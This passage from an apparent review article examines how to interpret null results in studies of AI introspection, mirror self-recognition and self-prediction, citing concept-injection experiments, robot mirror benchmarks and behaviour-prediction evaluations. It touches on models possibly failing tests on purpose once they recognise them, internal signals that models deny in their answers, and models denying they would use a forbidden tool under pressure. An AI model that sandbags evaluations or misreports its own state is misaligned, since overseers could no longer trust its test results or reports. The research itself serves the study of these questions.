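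The 30% figure is invented, and *EvalDetectBench* gives no evidence that models generally hide this ability, since the newest ones scored highest. But a model must be able to recognise a test to decide to fail it for that reason, so a null result is weakest as evidence in the models most likely to have the ability. In small models, the main reason to doubt a failure is that the question may have been too demanding. In the most capable models, clearer questions make that explanation less likely but do not rule out deliberate failure.

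## Can a model detect something about its own state and still answer no?

A model's activations can contain clear evidence that they were changed even when the model answers that it detects no change. Researchers study this with concept injection, in which they add the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects anything. This method lets the researcher choose the internal state, unlike studies in which a model predicts its own behaviour. In several models, the evidence of an injection is strong partway through the network but has mostly faded by the time the model answers.

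### How concept injection works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Lindsey picked 50 words at random. For each one, he prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word, and took the pattern of numbers from a single layer just before the model replied. He then multiplied the pattern by a number to set the strength of the injection and added it at the same layer in a new conversation, from just before the question until the end of the reply. Another model graded the replies.

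Injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network, where Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength. They never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

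### Why Claude missed most injections

The other 80% of trials failed in several ways. When the injection was weak, Opus 4.1 usually said it detected nothing, perhaps because the pattern had too little effect on its processing. When the injection was very strong, the concept dominated the reply. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me" instead of answering the question. The best strength varied between concepts, so any single setting will be too weak for some and too strong for others. But the model also failed to notice some concepts at strengths that were enough for others, which Lindsey considers a more genuine failure.

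Other failures depended on the scoring rule. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied that there had been an injection, used the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and then corrected itself. The trial counted as a failure because the word appeared before the model reported the injection.

In another trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection clearly affected this reply, but the reply is weak evidence of detection, because an injected pattern can push a model towards a word without the model detecting anything unusual. Lindsey allows that the model may have detected the injection and that something else, such as a tendency to refuse, hid the detection.

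He also tested versions of the Claude models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing. Some of the older models did better with this training, which suggests that reluctance had caused part of their failure. But some of the retrained versions often claimed to detect injections that had not happened.

### A Qwen model that almost always said no

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model detects something about its own state but does not report it in its answer. They mainly studied an openly available Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

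The researchers injected a concept while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply, then stopped the injection and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" A language model stores intermediate results from earlier text and uses them when it processes later text. The words were the same with and without an injection, so the model could detect one only through these stored results. The researchers began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

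The probability of "yes", averaged over nine concepts, was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. A researcher reading only the model's answers would almost always have seen "no".

The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper to the opening message, along with an explanation of how information from earlier activations can reach later processing. With these additions, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

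A greater readiness to say yes can't explain this, because under the assumptions used earlier to calculate d′, a change in response bias large enough to raise detections to 39.9% would also have raised false alarms to about 35%. The text made the model's answer depend far more on whether an injection had occurred.

### Reading the answer before the last layer

A language model converts the list of numbers from its last layer into a probability for each possible next token. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which roughly estimates what the model would answer if processing stopped there.

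Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 of the Qwen model's 64 layers. Trials with and without an injection began to differ at about layer 48. Between layers 58 and 62, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in trials with an injection. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the models coherently denied an injection, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more probable in the middle layers, relative to "no", than in trials without an injection. On unrelated questions, injections made "yes" relatively less probable, so the injections did not push the models towards "yes" in general.

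A "yes" at layer 60 is an intermediate result that later layers may correct or discard. Those layers are also part of the model, so it would be misleading to say that these models knew the answer and hid it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three reasons why the signal fades, none of which they tested. Training on human feedback may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, the text they learned from may rarely describe an AI that can introspect, or they may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar.

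They also checked whether the Qwen model's inner layers held information about which concept they had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and used the logit lens to read its choice of number at layer 62. They then calculated the mutual information, which is how much the choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. Guessing would give 0 bits, and perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

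The choices carried 0.61 bits of information about the injected concept without the explanatory text and 1.05 bits with it. So layer 62 held some information about the concept even when the yes/no answer barely depended on the injection. Identification was uneven. With the explanatory text, the model picked "programming" in nearly every trial where that was the right answer, but it also gave that choice 43% of the probability across all nine concepts.

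### Controls, and the opposite result in Llama

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the injections with other questions, because an injection might make a model more erratic or more agreeable about everything. When the answer was obvious, as in "Are you a human?", the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. It changed by up to 8 points on debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change on the injection question was 39.1 points, but with some of the other texts, the questions the model often got wrong changed more than the injection question did. Injection therefore seems to affect uncertain answers in general, as well as answers about injection.

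To check whether any long text would help, the researchers tried meaningless Latin filler, a cheerful piece about gardening and a history of introspection in human psychology. With the original question, none of these helped nearly as much as the explanatory text. Random patterns of the same size as the concept patterns raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for real concepts. The model was therefore not reacting to just any disturbance of that size.

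The wording of the question also had a large effect. When the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% with no added text and 84% with the Latin filler, this model's highest score with any prompt. They acknowledge that a model might answer this vaguer question based on how prominent the concept is, without any information about an intervention.

The same explanatory text had very different effects on two larger models. Accuracy in the table is the average of the "yes" rate with an injection and the "no" rate without one, so chance accuracy is 50%.

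| Model | No added text | Explanatory text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the text, Llama claimed an injection in 97% of trials that had none. Its accuracy implies that it said yes in only about 73% of trials with a real injection. That accuracy is far below chance, which means the injections still affected its answers, but by making it less likely to say yes.

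The prompt that works best for one model may not work best for another. An experimenter who always used the explanatory text would have concluded that Llama could not detect injections, and one who never used it would have concluded the same about the smaller Qwen model.

### Did the prompt supply an ability or a readiness to say yes?

The text mainly made Llama more likely to say yes. It did more than that for the smaller Qwen model, but it might have created an ability that the model lacked before. When macaques passed the mark test after training, it was similarly unclear whether the training had created an ability or revealed one they already had.

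Unlike the training that changed the macaques, reading a text doesn't change a model's parameters. The text also didn't include whether an injection had taken place in a particular trial, so that information had to come from the model's own activations. If a capacity is what a subject can do under suitable conditions, then a helpful prompt is one of those conditions, and this Qwen model had some capacity to detect injections even when it answered "no".

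*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that suppressing a model's tendency to refuse raised its detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The base version of the same model claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one, so the training that turns a base model into a chatbot seems to help create both the ability to distinguish the two cases and the reluctance to report an injection.

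Some claims of detection come from a bias toward answering yes. When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen3-235B at many of its layers, the model was about as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. They then focused on layers where this happened less. Even there, at one setting, the model answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it could feel its hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than either, so the bias explains only part of the effect.

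Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The injections shifted its answers towards "yes" by almost the same amount on questions about injection as on factual questions whose answer was no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. By this measure, a general shift towards "yes" accounted for the whole effect, and the model showed no sign of detecting anything.

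But the same model did well when it had to choose between sentences. With ten sentences and an injection into one of them, it picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With injections of different strengths into two sentences, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A general push towards "yes" can't help with either task. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in later layers, which leave the model less processing to make use of it.

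### Detecting that something is unusual

Even a correct "yes" may show only that the model detected something odd, since Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect a disturbance without identifying its content. When Qwen3-235B said a concept had been injected but named the wrong one, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partial information about the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept.

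The researchers also stopped the injection before the model began to reply. The model still claimed to detect the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Naming the concept correctly therefore seems to depend partly on the injection pushing the model towards the word while it writes.

Lindsey's 20% counts only trials in which the model named the right concept, so a model that detected a disturbance but wrongly answered "apple" would count as a failure. In Qwen3-235B, claims of detection reached 54% at the best layer, but correct naming did not exceed 14% at any layer. As with the mark test, a stricter scoring rule produces more null results.

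Detecting only that something was unusual would not be enough for the smaller Qwen model to do well on the nine-concept test, because it had to select a particular number from a shuffled list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injected pattern can persist and influence later processing without the model recognising it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on their findings.

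*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish a concept injected into their activations from a matched change to the prompt. In the prompt trials, the researchers injected nothing and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both seemed able to detect injections, but they often reported an injection in the prompt trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama scored near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

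The researchers conclude that success on the yes/no test could come from a general sensitivity to irregularity, but they do not claim that the models cannot introspect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that a prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations. A model that confuses the two cases may have information about its state and lack only information about the cause.

Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, which is more demanding than detection. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large. This rule would detect injections without representing the model's state in this sense. Conversely, a model could represent its own states this way and still fail the test because it was biased toward answering no. A null result on the yes/no test is therefore weak evidence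 against this stronger kind of introspection.

### Does unused information amount to a capacity?

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between what a model's activations contain and what the model can report. The researchers used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions from many stages of its training. The model read nine numbered sentences and had to say which one had received an injection. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to find that sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

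Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the released version, the classifier scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The information was easy to read almost from the start, and the main change was in the model's ability to report it.

One view is that the information already amounts to a capacity, because the model has what it needs to answer correctly and some obstacle is stopping it. The smaller Qwen model supports this view, since a page of text was enough to get it to use the information. If this is right, the early OLMo model's failure was a false negative, and a behavioural null is weak evidence until someone has looked inside the model.

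The other answer is that a system has a capacity only if it can use the information. A tree's rings record its age, and a forester can count them, but the tree cannot tell how old it is. Rubin and colleagues found something similar in OLMo before any training. Its parameters were random, yet the classifier still located the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, well above chance. An untrained network cannot do anything useful with that information. On this view, the early model's chance score was a fair measure of its capacity, however well the classifier did.

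The second answer fits better with treating a self-model as information that a system can use. But it does not make every "no" reliable, because whether a model can use information depends on the conditions. The released OLMo model located 89.6% of injections at the first layer but only 37.7% at layer 6, with the same strength and question. Someone who tested only layer 6 would have badly underestimated the model's ability to locate injections.

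If a classifier can read a trace of the injection inside the model, the behavioural null wasn't caused by a lack of information to report. The model may still have misread the question, defaulted to "no" or had no means of using the trace. If its answers start to follow the injection under another prompt, as the smaller Qwen model's did, the original null was a false negative. If they never do under many different prompts, the null becomes better evidence that the model lacks the capacity being tested, despite the trace.

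For safety, whether a model could later use information about its own state may matter more than whether it uses it now. Some researchers have proposed altering a model's activations during safety tests so that it does not realise it is being tested. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn against assuming that the model will not notice the alteration. If it said "no" when asked whether it had noticed, that would be little reassurance, since a different prompt might lead it to use the same information.

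## How can a test separate lack of capacity from lack of engagement?

Researchers surveyed for *The hidden side of animal cognition research* repeatedly complained that negative results are hard to interpret because an animal can fail a task for many reasons. An experimenter can build separate checks for most of these reasons into the test.

| Possible reason for the failure | Design feature that tests it |
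|---|---|
| The subject did not notice the evidence or did not care about it | A positive control, such as a mark it can see directly |
| It did not look, or gave up early | A separate record of looking and effort |
| It could not make the required response | Scoring a response it already makes |
| It did not understand the task | The same task with more and less help |
| It leans towards one answer | A forced choice |
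| There was little or nothing to detect | An estimate of the best possible score |
| The procedure did not suit this subject | Elicitation fitted to each subject |
| The study was too small to find an effect | A smallest effect of interest, fixed in advance |

### Positive controls

An ideal positive control requires everything the test requires except the capacity being tested. A visible mark on the wrist meets this standard only in part. An animal that rubs paint off its wrist notices the paint, wants it gone and can reach it, but it may never look in a mirror or understand what one does. A task in which the animal uses a mirror to find food checks for some of that understanding, so the two controls work best together.

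An obstacle to engagement sometimes disappears by accident. Murray and colleagues describe a gorilla that touched a water bottle to its face, which transferred paint from the mark to the bottle. At the mirror, the gorilla responded to the mark in real trials but not in sham ones. The paint on the bottle may have given it a reason to look for a mark, but it also gave the gorilla a source of information other than the mirror.

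A suitable control for an AI system that processes images is a plain perception task, such as naming the colour of a robot in full view. If the system fails this task, its failure to name its own colour from a reflection shows nothing about self-recognition.

### Measures of looking and effort

Vision-language models process images as well as text, so they can steer a simulated robot and take a mirror test with a body. In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them. Each model saw a room through the robot's eyes and never saw its own body directly. It had to use an unlabelled mirror to find out its body colour, walk to the cube of the same colour and declare that it had finished. It could move forwards or backwards or turn by 30 degrees, and it had 100 steps.

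Each model had 21 episodes in each of five conditions:

- **Mirror:** the basic task, with three cubes to choose from.
- **No mirror:** the same task with the mirror removed, so the model can only guess.
- **False statement:** the mirror is present, but the instructions begin by giving the robot the wrong colour.
- **Other robots:** one to six other robots move around the room and appear in the mirror, and some may have the same colour as the model's own robot.
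- **Clutter:** other robots and objects partly block the reflection, and the model ends by stating its own colour instead of choosing a cube.

A random guess among three cubes has a one-in-three chance of being right. In the clutter condition, a random guess from the list of ten colours has a 10% chance.

The researchers scored looking in the mirror separately from success. A model counted as having looked if the reflection came into view before it made its decision. The table gives the results for five of the models, all from the basic condition except the last column.

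| Model | Consulted the mirror | Chose the right cube | Right cube, finished episodes only | Named the right colour at least once | Named it with no mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 71% | 79% | 76% | 14% |
| Gemma4 26B | 100% | 57% | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 43% | 43% | 76% | 52% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 86% | 10% | 67% | 67% | 10% |

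Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view in every episode but chose the right cube in only 57% of them, so a failure to look at the mirror can't explain its errors. Inattention still might, because a reflection can be in the image without affecting what the model does next.

The episodes without a mirror provide a check on the successes. Sonnet chose the right cube in 52% of them, when it could only have been guessing or using some unintended cue. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Sonnet's 90% with the mirror is therefore less impressive than it looks, but the mirror did help. If the mirror made no difference, a gap this large between the two conditions would occur about 1.5% of the time.

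When the instructions gave the wrong colour, Sonnet's success fell to 14%, although it consulted the mirror every time. It could use the mirror in the basic condition, so it probably accepted the false statement, which was the first line of the instructions. Developers train chat models to follow instructions. GPT 5.1 scored 52% both with and without the false statement.

With other robots in the room, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 71%, while Gemma fell to 19%. A model could in principle pass this condition by checking which reflection moves when it does, as some animals seem to do at a mirror.

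In the clutter condition, Sonnet fell to 48% and no other model got above 24%. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that the models could not use a partly hidden reflection. But here the instructions asked the models only to explore the room and observe the other robots. Their own colour was mentioned only in an "identification" field that they had to fill in with every reply. Most of the models usually failed by not committing to a colour, which is what we would expect if they did not realise anyone wanted to know it.

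### A response the subject already makes

To choose a cube, the model has to walk to it and then stop, which takes skills unrelated to self-recognition. Gemma chose the right cube in 12 of its 21 episodes, chose the wrong one in three, and ran out of steps in six. But it correctly named its own colour at some point in 19 episodes, including at least seven of the nine it failed.

Ministral's results are more extreme. It chose the right cube in 10% of episodes, well below the one-in-three chance level, because it finished only three episodes and unfinished episodes count as failures. But it named the right colour in 14 of 21 episodes with the mirror and in only two without it. The researchers also told the models to keep exploring if uncertain, which may have discouraged some of them from finishing.

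Naming a colour at least once is a generous criterion because a model can name several, which probably explains how Sonnet named the right one in 76% of episodes without a mirror. Gemma and Ministral rarely named the right colour without a mirror, so their success with a mirror is much better evidence that they read their colour from the reflection. Most of their difficulty seems to have come after they extracted this information, although Ziliotto and colleagues describe both models as failing to extract and use what the mirror showed.

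With animals, an experimenter can score something the animal already does. The macaques that Rajala and colleagues studied groomed the skin around their head implants, so nobody had to teach them a response or make them care about the spot. Without a mirror, they groomed there occasionally and didn't fix their gaze on anything in particular. When they used the mirror, they turned to face it and looked into it as they groomed, and one of them smelled, licked and looked at his fingers. As with face-touching in the mark test, such a response needs a baseline measured without the mirror.

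### The same task with more and less help

Ziliotto and colleagues told their models to use "mirror evidence", so the models did not have to discover that a mirror mattered. In *MirrorBench*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied how much they told 18 models about the task. Each model saw a simulated scene with a body facing a mirror and had to move a hand until it touched a mark on the body. Only the instructions differed between the four levels of help. The table gives the success rates of three of the stronger models.

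| What the researchers told the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a mirror, and here is how to reason about it | 50% | 44% | 19% |
| There is a mirror | 9% | 24% | 27% |
| Nothing about the mirror | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing about the mirror, or about the mark being on its own body | 3% | 0% | 0% |

People using the same images and controls succeeded every time, so the scenes contained enough information to solve the task. An agent that moved at random succeeded 1.5% of the time.

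If the researchers had used only the last level, they would have recorded failure in nearly every model without knowing why. The first level is a partial positive control. Gemini could get the hand to the mark in half of the scenes, so its failures at the harder levels do not come entirely from poor control of the hand. But half is a low score for a control. Most of the smaller models could not do the task even with full help, so their failures at the last level provide almost no evidence about self-recognition.

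Telling the model that there is a mirror also removes part of the test, because the model no longer has to recognise the mirror by itself. Success at the first level shows that it can use a reflection when it knows what the reflection is, which is closer to using a mirror to find food than to passing the mark test.

Guo and colleagues designed each level to be harder than the last, but some models did better with less help. GPT-4.1 succeeded more often without the reasoning steps. The small model LLaVA-1.6-Llama3-8B moved the hand closer to the mark in only 6% of its steps when given the reasoning steps, compared with 31% without them and 45% when told nothing about the mirror. Long instructions can themselves hinder a weak model.

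Recording every step also helps to distinguish a model that moves at random from one that consistently moves towards the wrong place. The random agent got closer to the mark in about 49% of its steps, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 27% when it had not been told about the mirror. Guo and colleagues attribute such scores to the model confusing the two bodies and repeatedly reaching for the one in the mirror instead of the real one. A model that does this is treating the reflection as a separate object, as a macaque does when it threatens its reflected hand. This is better evidence of a failure to recognise the reflection than random movement would be.

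### A control for general knowledge

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether models can predict their own behaviour. They tested nine models but counted them as 12, because they tested three both with and without written reasoning. Their nine evaluations covered behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules.

One evaluation measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user insists on a different one. The model answers up to 20 questions in each of several school and university subjects, and the user disputes every correct answer. The researchers then ask the model to predict how often it gives in on each subject.

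The score is the correlation, r, between the predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour and 0 if there is no relation. A model that predicts the same rate for everything scores 0. The table gives the averages over all models and evaluations.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
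| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models scored 0.24 when asked about themselves, but their answers about capable AI agents in general predicted their own behaviour at least as well. The null result is this lack of any advantage from asking a model about itself. Without this comparison, the score might have been reported as modest self-knowledge because it is above zero.

The general question also serves as a positive control, because it uses the same items and requires the same kind of answer but no self-knowledge. The models' scores on it show that they could understand the task and do it to some extent.

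Other comparisons gave similar results. Given the same record of the tested model's past behaviour, a separate model predicted the rest of that behaviour better than the tested model did (0.28 against 0.19). The average of the other models' predictions about themselves also fitted a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did (0.35 against 0.24). Averaging cancels some of the errors in individual predictions, so it is fairer to compare one model's answers at a time. A single model's answers fitted its own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25.

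### Was there anything to know?

A low correlation is uninformative if even a perfect predictor could not have scored much higher. With only 20 questions, a model that gives in 30% of the time could easily have a measured rate of 20% or 40%, so even a perfect predictor of the true rates would not match the measured rates exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score that predictor could reach.

To estimate this ceiling, Blandfort and Pawar treated the measured rates as the true rates and simulated the whole measurement twice. The correlation between the two simulated sets is the measurement's reliability. A perfect prediction contains no noise, so it should correlate more strongly with one noisy set than the two noisy sets do with each other. Its expected correlation is the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8.

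The researchers left out any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5, and any where the model's behaviour never varied. In the remaining cases, the models' predictions about themselves typically reached 27% of the ceiling, while their predictions about AI agents in general reached 36%.

A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that there is anything about the individual model to know. If all models find chemistry hard, a model can predict its own chemistry score from general knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was its own:

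model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44.

The estimates ranged from about 0.04 to 0.97. The lowest was for a test of factual knowledge, where the models mostly did worse on the same subjects. A null result on that test shows very little, because there was almost no model-specific behaviour to predict. The highest was for a simulated airline, where a customer presses the model to break the company's policy.

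The models could have failed the airline evaluation because long conversations are hard to forecast, even if they had self-knowledge. They saw only the start of each conversation before making their predictions, and each had only seven situations to predict.

An evaluation of demographic bias provides better evidence. In it, models make yes/no decisions about matters such as loans and jobs for applicants who differ in age, sex and race. The model-specific share was 0.76, and the models could read every item in full before predicting. They scored 0.26 whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

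Even there, the null result is not complete, because the models' predictions about themselves contained some information that the other models' average behaviour did not (correlation 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the items carefully, which would help a model predict any system's behaviour.

The shares are upper limits, because a model may be unable to report some of its peculiarities. They also depend on which other models the researchers included.

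### Forced choice

Self-recognition tests can remove the effect of a model's reluctance to say yes by having it choose between two texts. Blandfort and Pawar used a similar method for behaviour. They described two situations and asked the model which one would make it more likely to act in a certain way, so it could not simply deny that it would ever act that way.

When the models had only descriptions, their average score was 0.04 with direct questions and 0.22 with forced choices, so some of their failure with direct questions came from the form of the question. When they had the exact items, they scored 0.24 with direct questions and 0.22 with forced choices, so forced choice did not help.

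The gain does not show that the models have self-knowledge, because a model could choose the right situation using general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. A forced choice controls for response bias, but a test of self-knowledge still needs to control for this general knowledge.

### Elicitation fitted to each subject

Cleaner wrasse respond to brown marks but not blue ones, and different language models need different questions to show that they can recognise a test. Fitting the procedure to each subject reduces the risk of a false negative, but an experimenter who tries 20 wordings and keeps the best will sometimes pick one that did well by luck. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this by choosing their wordings on one part of the data and scoring the predictions on another.

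They ran several checks on whether better elicitation would have revealed self-knowledge:

- **Consistency:** When they repeated the questions, the models gave similar answers, so the low scores did not come from erratic replies.
- **Deniable answers:** On four evaluations, they gave the model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in. By comparing lists, they could infer its answer about a sensitive behaviour without the model ever admitting to it. The correlation with actual behaviour was 0.00.
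- **Tone:** They asked in formal, informal and slang wording. In one evaluation, slang combined with a remark that models do this all the time raised one model's score from nothing to 0.47. The same wording did not work on the other models.
- **"You":** They rewrote the descriptions in the third person, so that a model asked about AI agents in general would not be prompted to imagine itself. The difference between the two questions stayed close to zero.

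The slang result shows that using the same wording for every model is risky, because an average over many models can hide one that needed a different question.

The researchers had chosen each wording by how well it worked for the six smaller models as a group, then used it for the larger ones too. To see what they might have missed, they went back and picked the best wording for each model and evaluation. This improved the predictions from descriptions by 0.07 on average and by 0.28 in one case. But they could do this only for the smaller models, so we can't tell much from it about whether the larger ones would have benefited more.

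Fitting a test to each subject also requires enough data from each one. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* recommends designing experiments with enough statistical power to detect effects within individual animals. With such data, an experimenter could distinguish a species in which every animal sometimes passes from one in which a few animals always pass.

Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their checks cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. They also could not tell whether the models recognised the evaluations as tests. Such recognition might explain why some of the larger models behaved so well that there was no variation to predict. They ran the models only at low reasoning effort, and a single number may not capture everything a model could report about its behaviour.

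### A smallest effect fixed in advance

Before scoring the final data, Blandfort and Pawar decided that an advantage of less than 0.05 in correlation would be too small to matter. This threshold was a fifth of the score that models had reached in the earlier data when they saw the exact items. They also wrote down what they would conclude from each possible confidence interval for the first method's advantage over the second. If the interval lay wholly between −0.05 and 0.05, they would call the methods equivalent. If it extended below −0.05 but its upper end was below 0.05, they would conclude only that the first method had no meaningful advantage. If it included zero and extended above 0.05, they would call the result inconclusive.

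On the eight evaluations covered by this plan, asking models about themselves instead of about AI agents in general changed the score by −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04. This rules out a meaningful improvement, but it doesn't show that the two questions are equivalent, because asking models about themselves may have made their predictions worse.

Blandfort and Pawar also compared larger models with smaller ones. The larger models' predictions about themselves from descriptions were better by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is compatible with either no improvement or a substantial one. The researchers conclude that model size does not change the overall pattern, but they acknowledge that this comparison cannot rule out a small improvement.

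### What each pattern of results supports

When a test includes a control, or when researchers repeat it under different conditions, the pattern of results is more informative than a single failure.

| Pattern | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the control and the test | The subject was not engaged, or lacks something more basic. It is almost no evidence about the capacity. | An easier control |
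| Passes the control and fails the test | The subject lacks the capacity, if the control made the same other demands | Any demand that the control left out, such as looking |
| Fails until the stake or wording changes | The earlier failure was a false negative | Whether the new version still tests the same capacity |
| Passes only after training | The subject can acquire the behaviour, but may not have had the capacity before | Whether it also does related things that nobody trained |
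| Has an internal signal but does not report it | The information is present, but the subject may be unable to use it | Whether another prompt makes its answers follow the signal |

The gorilla Mopie fits more than one of these patterns. He reacted to marks on his wrists but not to the one on his brow, so he passed the control but failed the test. However, he hardly looked at the mirror, and the wrist marks could not control for that. After training, he used a mirror to remove a sticker. If the training mainly gave him a reason to remove marks, his earlier failure was probably a false negative. If it instead taught him a response that he then repeated at the mirror, he may not have recognised himself either time.

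PropensityBench, one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, measures how often a model under growing pressure uses a tool that it has been told to avoid. When shown the exact items, the models scored 0.06 at predicting their own behaviour if the question was about themselves and 0.43 if it was about AI agents in general. The second question does not ask for self-knowledge, so the higher score does not show that a change of wording removed the failure.

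The result is not a clear case of passing the control and failing the test either. The models could have scored 0.43 on the question about themselves by repeating the answers they gave about AI agents in general, so ignorance alone does not explain their score of 0.06. When they had only a description, every model denied that it would ever use the tool, and the same reluctance probably lowered their scores here. Overcoming it might raise the score to 0.43, but a model would have to score higher than that to show that it knew anything specific about itself.
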